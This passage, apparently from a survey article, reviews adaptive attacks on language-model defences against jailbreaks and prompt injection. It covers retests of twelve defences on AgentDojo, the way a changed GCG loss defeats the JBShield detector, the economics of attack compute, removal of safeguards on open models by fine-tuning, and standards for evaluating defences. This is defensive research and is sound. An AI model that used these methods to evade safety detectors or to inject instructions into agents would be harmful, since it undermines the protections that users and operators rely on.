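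Developers often respond by stacking defences. If two defences each let through a share p₁ and p₂ of the same attack prompts, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Two defences that each let through 20% would together let through 4% if they failed independently, but 12% if ρ were 0.5. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that estimates built from separate measurements were too low in every comparison precise enough to tell. Their full stack also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, where the separate measurements had suggested 60%.

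### Twelve defences retested

*The Attacker Moves Second* is the broadest retest of text defences so far. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues took twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero, and attacked each with whichever methods they thought most likely to work. They had four kinds:

- GCG, as the gradient attack.
- An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, as described earlier.
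- An evolutionary search in which a language model proposes new versions of earlier attempts, and a second model scores the results from 1 to 10.
- A competition with more than 500 people and $20,000 in prizes.

Eight of the defences protect AI agents from prompt injection. The researchers tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles messages, travel bookings and office files. The table covers the seven that a developer can add to an existing model, here Gemini 2.5 Pro. The eighth, Meta-SecAlign, is a model trained to resist prompt injection. The fixed attack is a standard text supplied with the benchmark. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

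| Defence | Fixed attack | Evolutionary search | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 0% | 89% | 58% |
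| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 39% |

The search could send up to 800 queries per case but seldom needed that many. Among the cases where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110 across the models and defences.

The other five defences did no better. Meta-SecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the evolutionary search reached 96%. Data Sentinel, a detector, reportedly missed almost no attacks, but the reinforcement-learning attack got past it every time. The same attack always succeeded against StruQ, which, like Meta-SecAlign, trains a model to resist prompt injection, and against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. It succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt.

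They ran GCG only against RPO, where it reached 96% success. They still call gradient methods brittle, because the attack has to convert continuous vectors into tokens, and they recommend searching over text directly. One defence is too little evidence for that advice, and GCG did nearly as well there as the method they prefer. Their description also fits relaxation attacks better than GCG, which uses the gradient only to shortlist real tokens. *Claudini*'s token searches later made Meta-SecAlign write a chosen word in every test case. A better reason to search over text is probably convenience, since it needs no weights and can attack a whole system, including its filters.

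Instructions that ask the model to be careful blocked familiar attacks but did little against new ones. Training on a fixed collection of attacks didn't protect against different ones, and the same had happened with image classifiers trained on precomputed examples. The detectors missed planted instructions that read like normal office messages, and couldn't have caught them without also blocking many real messages. MELON depends on the attacker not knowing a hidden prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat it 76% of the time without knowing how the defence worked and 95% with full knowledge.

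The fixed attack is also a poor test of a defence. It succeeded on none of the cases against undefended GPT-5 Mini, while the evolutionary search succeeded on 75%. A useless defence added to GPT-5 Mini would therefore have scored perfectly against the fixed attack.

Some defences failed only partly. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded on 47% of cases with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would break these too, but they didn't test this. The human results support them to some extent. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69%. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search, and the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%.

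### An adapted attack that missed the weak point

Telling evaluators to use adaptive attacks doesn't guarantee that they will use good ones. JBShield is a detector that checks a chatbot's internal values for two signals, one for harmful content and one for a jailbreak attempt, and flags a prompt only if both are high. Its developers tested it against a GCG variant adapted to weaken the first signal and strengthen the second, and measured an attack success rate of 0% on Llama 3 8B.

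Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, pointed out that an attacker has to defeat only one of the two signals. They kept GCG's token search but changed its loss, and the attack's success rate averaged 46.2% over five configurations of the detector and peaked at 53.4%. Recalibrating the detector with more examples didn't remove the weakness. Both teams started from the same search algorithm, so the difference came from the choice of loss, as it had for one of the image defences that Croce and Hein tested.

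GCG could satisfy a term that depends on a few internal values, but not a perplexity term, which constrains every token. This weakens the view that the 2023 defences held up because discrete search is hard in general.

### Whether a high price protects

Ehghaghi and colleagues make the general argument that a defence that makes attacks expensive enough would deter most attackers, even if every attack eventually succeeds. Security engineers rate a lock or a cipher by its work factor, the effort needed to break it, and attackers with limited money choose targets that repay the effort. Jain and colleagues had argued much the same for text, where attacks already took a lot of compute.

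*TRACE* (2026) measures how much a defence helps by dividing the average effort per request by the success rate, which gives the effort per success, and comparing this with the same figure for the undefended model. Suppose an attack on an undefended model takes 20 tries per request on average and succeeds on 80% of requests, which is 25 tries per success. With a defence, it takes 90 tries and succeeds on 10%, which is 900 per success. The defence has multiplied the attacker's effort per success by 36, which would matter a great deal to someone typing prompts by hand, or to anyone whose account gets blocked after 50 refusals.

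The ratio applies to one attack, though, and an attacker can choose another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. The compute needed to reach 50% success rose from 31 to 45 trillion FLOPs with PAIR's rewriting, but only from 21 to 25 trillion with ready-made templates. The compute needed for the most efficient attack therefore rose by only about 16%. GCG was more successful against the version with extra safety training, where it succeeded on 67% of requests in ten steps, compared with 36% on the original model.

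Attacking a larger model also takes more compute, but the increase varies by attack. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the compute needed for 50% success rose 20-fold for GCG and 2.8-fold for the templates. Most of GCG's increase is unrelated to safety, because a model with 14 times as many parameters takes about 14 times as much compute to run.

An attacker can spread the cost of finding a suffix over many uses. Suppose a defence raises that cost from $2 to $200. If the suffix then works on 84% of new requests, as GCG's shared suffix did on Llama 2, an attacker who uses it on 1,000 requests pays about 24 cents per success. Boreiko and colleagues reply that developers will probably patch known templates and suffixes, so each would work only briefly. That is a fair point, but the protection then depends on how quickly the developer notices.

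An attacker can also search on a model that takes little compute to run, then transfer the result to the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this with GCG suffixes on Qwen3-8B, and 15% succeeded. That rate is low, but testing a finished suffix takes only one query, and an attacker with several suffixes for each request would probably succeed more often.

Attack searches keep needing less compute. With a modified gradient, a much smaller GCG search beat the full one on Llama 2, and a trained generator can write suffixes in seconds. A developer who relies on the search being too large to run has to guess how much compute next year's attacks will need. Jain and colleagues asked whether it is possible to prove a minimum compute budget for breaking a given defence, and none of the defences above comes with such a proof.

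Nasr and colleagues compare this with cryptography, where breaking a cipher takes more computation than any available technology can supply. They say a defence that falls to a cluster of GPUs in 24 hours shouldn't count as secure in that sense. They also say they aimed to find out whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break, so their results don't settle the economic question. A defence that takes 24 hours to break might protect well against spam but poorly against someone who wants to steal a company's data.

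An attacker with access to a model's weights can remove its defences by fine-tuning it. The fine-tuning in the functional homotopy experiments took only about 20 minutes. No text defence on an open model can therefore make an attack take more effort than fine-tuning. Making attacks take more effort can protect only hosted models, where the company controls the number of queries and sees who sends them.

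Defences are also harder to evaluate when attacks need more compute. If a defence makes a search take 100 times as much compute, a researcher who keeps the old budget will measure a lower attack success rate, even if every input that worked before still works.

### What a low success rate needs behind it

A defence paper in 2026 should first show that its attack often succeeds on the undefended model with the same budget. It should also show how well the attack searches on problems with a known solution. The fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini fails the first check.

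The attacker should know the whole defence, and the attack's loss or score should target whatever the defence computes. JBShield's developers nominally met this condition, so evaluators should also explain why their loss is the right one and ideally try several. They should use more than one family of attack too, since the guard classifier that let through 3% of one attack let through 19% of another.

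Many papers now do part of this. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports tests of a jailbreak detector against TAP and two other published methods that adjust to the detector's responses, and against a random search aimed at the detector. These tests are much better than a fixed list of prompts, but the developers chose and ran the attacks themselves, mostly using general methods not designed for this detector.

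The paper should plot attack success against budget until the curve levels off, and include restarts. In the retest of the twelve defences, a single run of the evolutionary search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and Nasr and colleagues suspected that parallel runs would use extra queries better. The paper should also report how the defence makes the agent worse for ordinary users. The agent completes about half as many tasks with PIGuard, which otherwise looks like the best defence in the table above. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol that measures how useful an agent remains compared with an undefended one, how much extra computation the defence needs, and how often the agent interrupts the user for approval.

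Researchers should also read the attacks that are counted as successes. In the StruQ tests, the attacker model learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which reveals little about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand for this reason. They also advise researchers to attack their own defences manually and to publish them in a form that outsiders can easily attack.

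### Defences that have held so far

Few defences have passed a strong adaptive test, and in most cases their own developers ran it. After breaking JBShield, Derya and Sunar built a replacement called RTV. It measures how strongly a prompt triggers the model's refusal signal at several layers and token positions, then flags prompts whose pattern differs from those of ordinary and harmful requests. To get an answer, an attacker has to suppress the refusal signal while keeping the pattern normal, and these goals conflict. Derya and Sunar's best attack, with full knowledge of RTV, succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much compute as a normal run. If a normal run takes an hour on one graphics card, the attack takes 13 hours, well within the budget that Nasr and colleagues consider.

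*SpanGuard* (2026) describes a defence against prompt injection that divides whatever an agent reads into blocks and decides separately whether each block may give instructions. Its developers tested it with two adaptive searches modelled on the evolutionary one above, and they report that it stayed highly resistant to both. OpenAI's figure of under 4% for GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 also comes from a developer's own test, since OpenAI trained both the attacker and the target.

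Nasr and colleagues left out one group of defences, which includes CaMeL, because they considered their attacks guaranteed to fail against it in most of their scenarios. In these systems the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so a planted instruction can't add a step to the plan. A better search wouldn't remove this restriction, because it comes from the system's structure. But an agent that must read an email to learn what to do next can't plan this way, so the defence covers only some tasks and makes the agent less useful.

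*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. An attacking agent spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from a chatbot under nine defence setups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. One defence used ordinary program code to check each answer before showing it to the user, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a check can work when the developer knows exactly which strings must not appear. Dangerous instructions have no fixed string to look for, so a chatbot that has to withhold them still needs a model to judge the text, and an attacker can search for inputs that mislead that model.
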